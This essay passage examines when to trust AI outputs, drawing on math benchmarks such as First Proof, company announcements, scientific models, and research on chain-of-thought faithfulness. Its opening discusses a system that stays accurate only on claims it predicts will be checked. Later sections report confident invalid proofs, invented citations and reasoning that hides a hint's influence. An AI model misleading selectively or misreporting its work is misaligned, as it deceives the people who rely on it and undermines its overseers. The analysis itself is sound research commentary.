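The inference becomes weaker still if the source might mislead selectively. Unlike a thermometer, a system that can predict which of its claims people will check could be accurate on those and inaccurate on the rest. Suppose a recipient thinks a system has a 10 per cent chance of being like this, and that such a system would assert 90 per cent of false claims when it predicted no check. The overall rate of false assertion for unchecked claims is then 0.9 × 5 per cent plus 0.1 × 90 per cent, or 13.5 per cent. The system's assertion therefore raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.87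 instead of 0.95, and a prior of 0.1 to 0.43 instead of 0.67.

A longer record of the same sort would not help, because an honest system and a selectively misleading one would both do well on the questions they expected people to check. It would help to pick some of the system's claims at random after it has made them and check those thoroughly. If the system cannot predict which claims people will pick, it cannot protect its record by being accurate only on those.

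### The record in mathematics

First Proof tried to avoid several of these problems. Each round used ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but had not published. Experts therefore knew the answers, but they were unlikely to be in a model's training data.

Eleven mathematicians set the ten problems in the first round of First Proof on 5 February 2026 and gave everyone a week to solve them. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that when the organisers themselves tried the problems on AI systems, they got confident proofs of all ten. Two of the proofs were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. If a system offers a confident proof whatever the problem, its confidence is no evidence that the proof is right.

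The companies' unreleased models did better. OpenAI said that six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) later counted five for OpenAI and six for Google DeepMind, one of which experts disputed. Together the two companies had solved about eight problems, at least partially, while publicly available models had solved three. But this record partly reflects human selection. OpenAI explained in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people.

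In the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", which are programs that call a publicly available model many times and combine its answers. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The organisers then gave the 39 solutions random animal names and sent them to 30 expert mathematicians, at least two of whom refereed each solution. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One of these solutions used a new approach that impressed the referees.

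That figure of seven combines the best work of four systems, and other ways of counting give very different rates. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the harness of that name passed on six problems, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone passed on four of the nine that the paper analysed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test set from the same round by dropping one error-prone system and keeping only the solutions on which the referees agreed. Of the 16 that remained, 13 were flawed and 3 were correct. This is the generality problem again, because all these figures come from one set of solutions and a person deciding whether to believe the next proof has to choose among them.

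The failures differed in whether the system acknowledged that its solution was incomplete, which matters for the rate *f*. One problem concerned a stochastic partial differential equation, which describes a quantity that changes under random disturbance. Referees rejected three of the four solutions. Two of those three had acknowledged gaps. The third, from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, was presented as a complete and unconditional proof, but it depended on an incorrect citation that a non-expert would have struggled to spot. On a geometry problem, the same model quoted a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that contains no such theorem. ProofCouncil also failed on the geometry problem, but clearly labeled its solution as partial. A pass rate counts all these failures equally, although only the unjustified claims of success would have misled anyone.

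The third round, in October, took this into account. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that a wrong solution could lose points, while a blank page or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness. Five systems passed on 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of the ten problems. ProofCouncil came first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. The problems and the scoring had both changed, so these results should not be combined with those of the second round. Ten problems are also very few. At the usual 95 per cent level, nine out of ten is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

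First Proof tests whether a system's proofs are correct, which is slightly different from whether its results are true. Some of the problems stated the conclusion and asked only for a proof, and on others a system could reach the right answer by an invalid argument, so a solution could fail even though its conclusion was right. The scores show how far to believe a system when it offers an argument as a complete proof.

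People had chosen all of these problems, and their choices may have favoured the machines or worked against them. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, instead took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly sampled recent mathematics papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to prove or refute each one, and two stronger models then tried those it left unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, leaving 75 conjectures unresolved. A typical attempt cost between 40 cents and two dollars.

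A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed each proposed solution, and 84 per cent passed. That is about 105 solutions, or slightly more than half of the original 200 conjectures. Some of these successes were not very impressive. About 60 per cent of the counterexamples that came from the first two attempts and passed review were objects a specialist would have tried straight away. A few, such as a graph with a single point, were so simple that whoever posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude them.

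This test has a random sample and a known number of attempts, which company announcements usually lack. Its weakness is that a copy of the model marks the answers, and a copy may well miss the model's errors. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same difficulty in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. They report that their system's own verifier accepted solutions to nine problems in each of two First Proof rounds, and they warn that such acceptances differ from expert validation.

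*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how good machine reviewers are. It presents OSVerify, a system in which one component searches a proof for possible errors and another decides whether each suspected error is real and serious. Nie and colleagues tested it on solutions to First Proof problems that human experts had already judged. Of these solutions, 35 were valid and 59 invalid, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The tests deliberately used fairly weak models. With wrongful rejections limited to 5 per cent of the valid solutions, OSVerify caught 58 per cent of the invalid ones, compared with 36 per cent for a vote among 16 ordinary model reviews.

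Bayes' theorem can turn these rates into the probability that a solution was valid given that it passed review. Before any review, 37 per cent of the solutions were valid. About 47 per cent of those that passed the vote would be valid, and about 57 per cent of those that passed OSVerify. A favourable machine review was therefore evidence of validity, but a proof that had passed one was still not much more likely to be right than wrong. If only one solution in a hundred had been valid before review, experts would have had to read about 45 solutions that passed OSVerify for every valid one.

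Nie and colleagues then ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions of all 11 still held after corrections.

This result supports two different judgements of the same model. In these papers, none of its proofs was correct as written, but none of its theorems turned out to be false. Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true can take some reassurance from the theorems' record, while someone who plans to reuse a lemma from the middle of a proof should pay more attention to the errors in the proofs. These judgements do not show how the model compares with people, because OSVerify also found mistakes in papers that leading journals had already published, and 11 preprints about famous problems are not a random sample.

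The same project shows that repeated checks can all miss the same mistake. Three mathematicians had written an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than fifty years. Twelve rounds of review by leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI found nothing wrong with an early draft. OSVerify then found a mistake, which the authors repaired. If the twelve reviews had been independent, each with even a one in three chance of noticing the mistake, all twelve would have missed it less than 1 per cent of the time, so it is more likely that they shared a blind spot.

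### When only successes are announced

Most people learn what these systems can do from announcements, and companies choose what to announce. Before OpenAI released its 722 papers in October, it had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published the results it judged significant enough. These form 372 families of related results, roughly one for every eleven problems.

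If a company checks every proof carefully and publishes only the correct ones, readers have more reason to believe the published results. But if the check is imperfect and successes are rare, many of the published results can be wrong. Suppose a model correctly solves 360 of 4,000 problems, and for 2 per cent of the other 3,640 it produces a faulty proof that nobody at the company notices. The company will then publish 360 correct results and about 73 wrong ones, so about one published result in six will be wrong.

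OpenAI's error rate is not known. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results were released without full verification. About 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after the release, the company withdrew three papers because of a wrong sign and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is only a minimum for the number of serious errors, since people had hardly begun to read the papers. The errors are also not independent, because the wrong sign was in one paper and the other two were withdrawn because they relied on it.

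Reporting only successes most distorts predictions about what the system will do next. Someone who has seen 372 families of successes and no failures will expect the model to succeed on the next problem. Knowing that there were about 4,000 attempts corrects their estimate of the overall success rate, but not of the rate for any particular kind of problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that OpenAI should also publish the problems that its model failed to solve. With that list, mathematicians could work out separate success rates for, say, algebra and geometry. Knowing how the model failed would be even more useful, because a model that gave up on 3,600 problems deserves much more trust than one that produced 3,600 wrong proofs for the company to filter out.

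A system can also look impressive by choosing questions it can answer. Some mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because they doubted anyone at the company would have thought of such specific questions.

An announcement can mislead even when the mathematics is sound. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that solved them. The owner of the website that listed the problems used "open" to mean only that he did not know of a solution. The solutions were genuine, but finding them was not evidence that GPT-5 could solve open problems.

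### Results with no derivation to ask for

A mathematician who doubts a theorem can ask for the proof, but many useful results of learned systems come with nothing comparable. When a network predicts the shape of a protein, tomorrow's temperature or the presence of a tumour, it does not go through steps that a person could check one at a time, so its users have to rely on its record. These records are often better than those in mathematics, however, because the right answer eventually becomes known.

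AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts how a protein folds from the sequence of its building blocks. In CASP, the field's long-standing blind test, competitors predict structures that laboratories have just measured but not yet released. This is a held-out test because it uses cases the system did not see in training. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the level at which experimental measurements agree with each other.

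AlphaFold also gives each part of a structure a confidence score, which can itself be tested. A source is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the claims it makes with 90 per cent confidence are true. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 experimental maps. The predictions typically differed from the experimental structures by about 1 ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre, while two experiments on the same protein typically differed by 0.6. The confidence scores were useful, but some parts predicted with very high confidence were clearly wrong. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. A biologist who plans to design a drug around one detail of a structure would still do well to measure that detail.

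Weather forecasting has an even better record, since every forecast can be checked within days and nobody can choose which days count. Google DeepMind trained its GenCast model on weather up to 2018 and tested it on 2019. Results published in December 2024 showed that GenCast was more accurate than the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' system, the leading conventional one, on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures. GenCast produces many forecasts at once, so its calibration is easy to check. If 30 per cent of its forecasts show rain on a given day, it should rain on about 30 per cent of such days. The European centre has run a learned model alongside its conventional one since February 2025. The record is still limited, because the most dangerous storms are rare and a changing climate produces conditions that no past test contains.

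In medicine the strongest evidence comes from randomised trials. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned more than 105,000 women either to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI system scored the scans and sent most of them to a single radiologist. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, the trial also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which screening had presumably missed. Results from January 2026 put these at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give good reason to think that the AI-supported procedure was no worse. The trial tested radiologists working with the system, so it does not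 show that anyone should accept the system's reading alone.

Replication matters here because a system that works in one hospital may fail in another with different scanners and patients. Mathematics has no real equivalent of these tests. No later event can confirm a theorem about all whole numbers, and however many cases a computer checks, there may be an exception among the rest.

### Accuracy, explanation and robustness

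In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that accuracy can matter more in medicine than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to use both because they had evidence that the drugs worked. By contrast, many treatments with a convincing theory behind them turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that regulators should demand careful evidence of how well a system performs at a particular task. If they insist on explanations instead, patients may receive less accurate diagnoses.

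A case from the 1990s shows what worries his critics. Researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and one of them learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatic patients. People noticed the problem only because that program produced readable rules. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it because it might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to tell.

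London's position can accommodate this case if "accuracy" means performance in actual use, as a trial would measure it. But a trial is slow and expensive, and reading a rule might reveal the danger before any patient was harmed. Cynthia Rudin also questions whether people usually have to choose between readability and accuracy, because for many kinds of data a readable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch object that a doctor who cannot say why a system recommends a treatment cannot help a patient weigh the reasons for it, however accurate the system is.

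Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that even a reliable system may fail to give its users knowledge. His main example is a network that learned to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. It did extremely well in testing, but the positive and negative images came from different collections, and the network partly relied on irrelevant differences between them, such as how much space there was above the patient's shoulders. Accuracy can also be high simply because a disease is rare. If 2 per cent of patients have the disease, a program that never detects it is right 98 per cent of the time.

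Vandenburgh compares such a system to a stopped clock. A person who looks at the clock when it happens to be right has a true belief and a good reason for it, since clocks are usually reliable, but does not know the time. He explains that the belief is not safe. Philosophers call a belief safe if the person holding it could not easily have been wrong. The person looking at the clock would have been wrong a minute later, and the X-ray network's diagnosis might have been wrong if the patient had stood a little lower. Vandenburgh concludes that people should trust a system only if they can know that its outputs are correct, which requires the system to be robust, meaning that it still gives right answers when circumstances change slightly.

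A reliabilist can reply that robustness matters only because a fragile system will eventually make mistakes. On this view, if the network remained accurate in every hospital that used it, its use of the space above the shoulders would be no reason to distrust it. The disagreement has little practical effect where people can keep testing a system under the conditions in which they use it, but it matters when they have to rely on its past record in new conditions. A system that gets right answers from irrelevant features may lose its accuracy there without warning.

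The safety condition needs care in mathematics because a true theorem could not have been false, so in one sense no belief in it could have been wrong. Anna could still have reached her belief by a method that might easily have led her to a false one. The useful test is therefore whether the same system, working in the same way on a similar problem, could easily have produced an equally confident but wrong result. In the second round of First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave an essentially flawless proof on one problem and, in the same run, a confident but invalid one on another.

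## Derivation, and what it adds to a source's word

The system presented both proofs from that run with the same confidence, and its track record was the same for each, so a reader could not use either fact to decide which proof to believe. But the proofs differed in their steps, and a referee who worked through them could accept one proof and reject the other without knowing how often the system had been right before.

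### What a reader must be able to repeat

A derivation is reproducible if any competent reader who accepts its premises and rules can work through the written record and confirm that each step follows. The record must contain everything needed for the check beyond the knowledge such readers already share. The check does not use facts about who produced the record or how. "8051 = 83 × 97" meets this standard for anyone who can multiply.

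People also call a result reproducible when a system gives the same answer again, which is a much weaker property. Repetition averages out random errors, but it makes a systematic error look more certain. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, lies south of the Ajay River in India. It does, but the model answered "no" 126 times. At that rate, someone who asked once would be wrong 63 per cent of the time, and someone who took the majority of five answers would be wrong about 73 per cent of the time.

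A stricter kind of repetition reproduces the computation bit for bit. An engineer runs the same weights on the same input, with the same random seed (the number from which a program generates its "random" choices) and the same order of arithmetic, and gets the same output. This can confirm that a company's model wrote a proof the company attributes to it, but not that the proof is right, because the repetition also reproduces any mistakes.

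An account of how the system reached its answer describes events inside a computer, whereas a derivation describes how a result follows from premises.

### Why a good reason need not be the cause

A language model can write a correct justification that played no part in how it got the answer. Researchers who traced the computation inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This account misdescribes the computation, but it is a valid derivation, and anyone who follows it will find that 36 + 59 is 95.

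Equally, a true account of what produced an answer may give no reason to believe it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in language models and then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first input, then adds its second input, so inputs of 10 and 2 give a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it misstated the range in only 1 of 30.

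The misleading names helped cause the wrong answer, but they give no reason to accept it. A programmer can correct the answer by doing the arithmetic, without knowing that the names mattered. But someone who wants to predict when Gemma will next make such a mistake needs to know about the names, because the arithmetic won't help with that.

Causal explanations can also be hard to extract from the network itself. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over those it made with the transcript alone.

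### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They usually have to test faithfulness indirectly, because nobody can simply read the cause of an answer from the network.

One method is to plant a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models and added six kinds of hint, such as an answer that someone else favoured. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Across 41,832 runs, the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

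These rates depend partly on how researchers score the text. Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search also found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it, but final answers normally leave out most of the reasoning. More encouragingly, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than other models.

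Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions like the one about the salt flat, asking whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model tended to give both questions the same answer and that answer matched its general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Some of the contradictions may have arisen because the difference in wording led the model to recall different facts. That cannot explain all of them, because in 18 per cent of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model kept the facts the same and changed its argument.

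Other experiments change the reasoning itself. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by a small model, Gemma-2-9B, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On school-level word problems, the model silently ignored the false step and still reached the right answer 94.5 per cent of the time. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it followed the false step to a wrong answer 40.9 per cent of the time. The two sets used different kinds of alteration, but in a matched comparison, changes to numbers led to wrong answers about 16 times as often on hard arithmetic as on the word problems.

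In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict a model's final answer while the model was still writing. On questions that mostly required recalling facts, the probes could often identify the answer long before it appeared in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' predictions and the text mostly progressed together, though less closely for one of the two large models than for the other. Stopping the model once a probe's confidence was high could cut 80 per cent of the text on the easier questions and 30 per cent on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

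So the written reasoning seems to contribute more to the answer when the question is hard. But even then, readers may not be able to tell which parts mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models many times from each step of their reasoning and measured how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two steps began with almost the same words about a possible error. One made no difference, while the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to about 94 per cent. AI judges that read only the text found the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best performance the measurements would have allowed.

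Faithfulness is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured both and found no consistent association across models and tasks. This is less surprising given that an explanation can faithfully describe a bad method. In Jia and Mu's experiment, for example, the false steps that Gemma followed produced its wrong answers.

A correct answer may also come with reasoning that does not establish it. Arcuschin and colleagues report an example from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. The problem was to find the positive whole numbers *n* for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. But for larger *n* it tried a single example, which failed, and wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out all the others. In a separate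 conversation, the same model judged that step obviously invalid.

A real derivation is short. Suppose there is a solution with *n* at least 3.

1. Since 2aⁿ and 4cⁿ are even, 3bⁿ is even, so *b* is even.
2. Then 3bⁿ and 4cⁿ are both divisible by 4, so 2aⁿ is too, and *a* is even.
3. Now 2aⁿ and 3bⁿ are both divisible by 8, so 4cⁿ is too, and *c* is even.
4. Halving *a*, *b* and *c* therefore gives a smaller solution, to which the same argument applies. Positive whole numbers cannot go on shrinking forever, so there was no solution to begin with.

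A similar argument using division by 3 deals with *n* = 2. Someone who follows these steps can be sure of the answer even if the model guessed it.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is often more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. This applies when the reasoning is supposed to show how a model works, or when it supports an answer only loosely, as in a medical diagnosis. It does not apply to a complete proof, because a reader can certify the theorem from the text alone, whatever led the model to write it.

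### Transferability, and evidence that stays with its owner

Mathematicians sometimes refuse to count overwhelming evidence for a claim as a proof. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) tries to explain why. A proof is transferable, in Easwaran's sense, if a reader with the right expertise can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without knowing who produced it or how.

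The main example is the Miller–Rabin test, a quick way to check whether a large number is prime. The tester picks smaller numbers, called bases, at random and does a short calculation with each. A prime number passes with every base, but Michael Rabin proved that a number that is not prime passes with at most a quarter of them. The chance that such a number passes with *k* random bases is therefore at most 1/4ᵏ. Suppose a mathematician initially thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that some number is prime, and then it passes with 20 random bases. The chance that it is not prime is now less than one in a billion.

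The number 91 illustrates what the written record leaves out. To test whether 91 is prime, the tester raises each base to the 45th power and divides by 91. The base passes if the remainder is 1 or 90. Base 2 leaves a remainder of 57, which proves that 91 is not prime (it is 7 × 13). But base 10 passes. 10³ is 1 less than 11 × 91, so it leaves a remainder of 90, and so does its 15th power, 10⁴⁵. Of the 90 possible bases, 18 pass.

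An author who wanted people to believe that 91 was prime could list those 18 bases with a correct calculation for each. A reader who thought the author had chosen them at random would conclude that, if 91 were not prime, the chance of this result was at most one in 69 billion. The arithmetic would contain no errors. The reader could easily notice the factors of 91, but not those of a number hundreds of digits long.

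An author who chose the bases at random has excellent evidence that the number is prime, but cannot put all of it on paper, because a list of bases does not show that they were chosen at random. The reader has to take the author's word for that. A single failing base, however, proves that the number is not prime, even if the author searched for years to find it.

Easwaran considers two repairs. The first is for mathematicians to agree to take their bases from a fixed list, such as the digits of π. But an author who needs only some prime from a large set could search the set for a composite number that passes the test with those bases. The second is for readers to choose their own random bases. Easwaran grants that this makes the evidence reproducible, like that of a good experiment, but says that the reader then has new evidence instead of the author's proof. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized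 Arguments are Transferable*, replies that parts of Easwaran's definition of transferability are unsuitable, and that randomised arguments are transferable on any suitable definition.

The dispute matters little to a reader with a computer, who can rerun the test without trusting the author, but it matters more to someone who has only the written record. Similarly, an interactive zero-knowledge proof can convince the person who chose the random questions without convincing someone who later reads the answers.

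In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, the philosopher Don Fallis (2002) argues that mathematicians have no good reason to treat probabilistic evidence as inferior to proof. He considers which of their goals could justify doing so. The goal of certainty does not, because mathematicians accept the classification of the finite simple groups (basic building blocks of symmetry), whose proof runs to about 10,000 pages and almost certainly contains some invalid steps. A probabilistic primality test can easily have a smaller chance of error. They also can't say that a deductive proof guarantees its conclusion if nobody has made a mistake, because published proofs often leave out steps. Independence from experience does not justify the preference either, because long calculations depend on paper and computers.

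Easwaran concedes all of this about an individual mathematician's belief but argues that transferable proofs benefit the community. Nobody needs special authority, and if standards of rigour rise, later readers can find mistakes in old arguments. He leaves open whether these benefits are worth the knowledge mathematicians give up by insisting on transferable proofs.

Fallis seems right about the honest person who picked the bases, but readers of a learned system's output are rarely in that person's position. If a model writes that it checked an equation at 1,000 random points, its readers cannot tell from the text whether it chose the points at random, kept only those that worked, or did no calculation, so they are relying on its testimony.

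### When the source stops mattering

A complete proof seems to make its author's reputation irrelevant. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) states this as a claim about probability. In its example, Arthur hears a surprising statement about rocks from a famous geologist and another from a delinquent teenager. If neither gives reasons, Arthur sensibly believes the geologist far more readily. But if both present equally good technical cases, and Arthur understands them and verifies their references, the geologist has at most a minor advantage.

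Yudkowsky represents the situation as a chain of causes:

truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief.

A true claim tends to have good arguments for it, and experts tend to believe what good arguments support. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that a good argument exists, and so that the claim is true. But once Arthur knows how good the argument is, the expert's belief tells him nothing more:

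P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

Statisticians say that the argument screens off the expert's belief, or that truth and the expert's belief are conditionally independent given the argument. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for part of the night and makes a pavement slippery. Someone who learns that it is night has more reason to expect a slippery pavement, unless they already know that the sprinkler is on.

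The equation assumes that the reader has evaluated the argument fully, which readers seldom do. Suppose that 90 per cent of one source's proofs are valid and only 20 per cent of another's, and that the reader accepts every valid proof. If the reader also catches every invalid one, the difference between the sources can be ignored, because any proof that passes is valid. If the reader misses 30 per cent of invalid proofs, a proof that passes is about 97 per cent likely to be valid if it came from the better source, but only about 45 per cent likely if it came from the worse one. If the reader misses only 1 per cent, the figures are 99.9 and 96 per cent. The source matters less as the checking improves, but it still matters unless the checking is perfect.

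Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can eliminate reliance on authority completely, because a better expert is more likely to know of evidence against a claim, and because judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that a reader lacks. The worry about contrary evidence applies to a diagnosis, which a further test could overturn, but not to a valid proof, since its conclusion follows from its premises whatever is discovered later.

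The chain also assumes that experts are sensitive to the truth only through the argument in question. This assumption can fail when the argument is bad. The conclusions of the 11 OpenAI preprints all still held after their proofs were corrected, so someone who finds an error in the next preprint may still have reason to think its theorem is true because of who announced it.

### Hume on long demonstrations

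Even careful readers make mistakes, especially in long proofs. In *Of Scepticism with Regard to Reason*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume observed that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are certain but that people can make mistakes in applying them. He concluded that we must judge each demonstration partly by how often our reasoning has gone wrong before, so that all knowledge turns into probability.

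Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing an error that the reader did not detect. If the errors are independent, the probability that the proof has none is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. For a proof of 100 steps, it is about 90 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of no undetected errors in 1,000 steps, the chance of an undetected error in each step would have to be about 0.001 per cent.

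The theorem's chance of being true can be higher than 37 per cent, because an error in the proof may be harmless or easy to repair, as mathematicians expect of most errors in the classification of the finite simple groups. More checking can also help a great deal. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* summarises Hume's observation that mathematicians gain confidence by rechecking their work, asking colleagues and seeing how people respond to publication. If a second reader catches nine in ten of the remaining errors, the chance that none is left rises from 37 to about 90 per cent, assuming the second reader does not tend to miss the same errors as the first.

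Hume went further. Our estimate of our own reliability might be wrong, and so might our estimate of that estimate, and he thought each new doubt would weaken the belief until nothing was left of it. Few philosophers have accepted this. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove's verdict that it is "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". One problem is that an estimate of 37 per cent could be too low as easily as too high.

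The modest version of Hume's point is enough to show that a derivation does not remove the need for trust. A person who has checked a derivation has to trust the checking, just as a person who accepts a theorem on testimony has to trust the source. The checking may include the work of referees and of the people who proved the theorems that the derivation cites.

### Dishonest sources and convincing mistakes

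The change in what a person has to trust matters most when the source may be dishonest. A liar can assert a falsehood as easily as a truth, and someone who relies on testimony can judge the liar only by record and manner. A derivation takes away much of this power because the validity of a step does not depend on the source. A dishonest source can still choose which truths to prove, but cannot get a reader who checks every step correctly to accept a theorem that does not follow from the agreed premises.

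This protection is part of what makes an argument a proof. The blog post *Deductive proofs* (2012) connects Easwaran's transferability with the idea that deduction has a "built-in opponent". A proof is written as if for a critic who grants the premises but objects to any step that does not follow. An argument that satisfies this critic does not depend on goodwill between writer and reader.

Real readers are less thorough than this imagined critic, and a source can take advantage of that. Suppose a reader accepts 1 per cent of invalid proofs. If a source writes 300 invalid proofs of the same false claim, and the reader's errors are independent, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the reader would accept at least one. A source that could predict which proof the reader would accept could send only that one, and the reader's low error rate would then be no protection.

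Selection can have a similar effect without any intention to deceive. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that when people choose from a large pool of answers, they may pick the most misleading one.

Learned systems produce convincing wrong proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions by language models. Only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from OpenAI's o3. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), one task was to prove a partly false theorem about networks, and several models invented properties of networks to do so. In a different task, another model did all the work needed to refute a false statement, then asserted that the statement was true.

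Newer models prove much harder theorems, but some of their faults are still hard to spot. *IMProofBench* (2025), whose results now include models from 2026, found that logical errors were the most common kind of error in research-level proofs. They appeared in 40 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. A reader can detect an invented reference by looking it up, but has to understand the mathematics to notice an unfounded assumption or an implication that does not hold.

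Human proofs can also be convincing and wrong. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993 to applause and worldwide headlines. A reviewer then found a serious flaw, which Wiles took another year to repair. But mathematicians used to get more help from the way a paper was written. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would once also have been a terrible mathematical writer, who emphasised the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal."

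Polished writing was a useful signal because it was more common in sound papers than in unsound ones. If it appears in 90 per cent of sound papers and 20 per cent of unsound ones, seeing it multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 4.5. If it appears equally often in both, it is no evidence of soundness. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) notes that mathematicians develop intuitions about how reliable human papers are. Those intuitions may not carry over to machines. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared human and AI proofs of theorems from Euclid's *Elements* and found that, in the earlier results they cited, the AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs.

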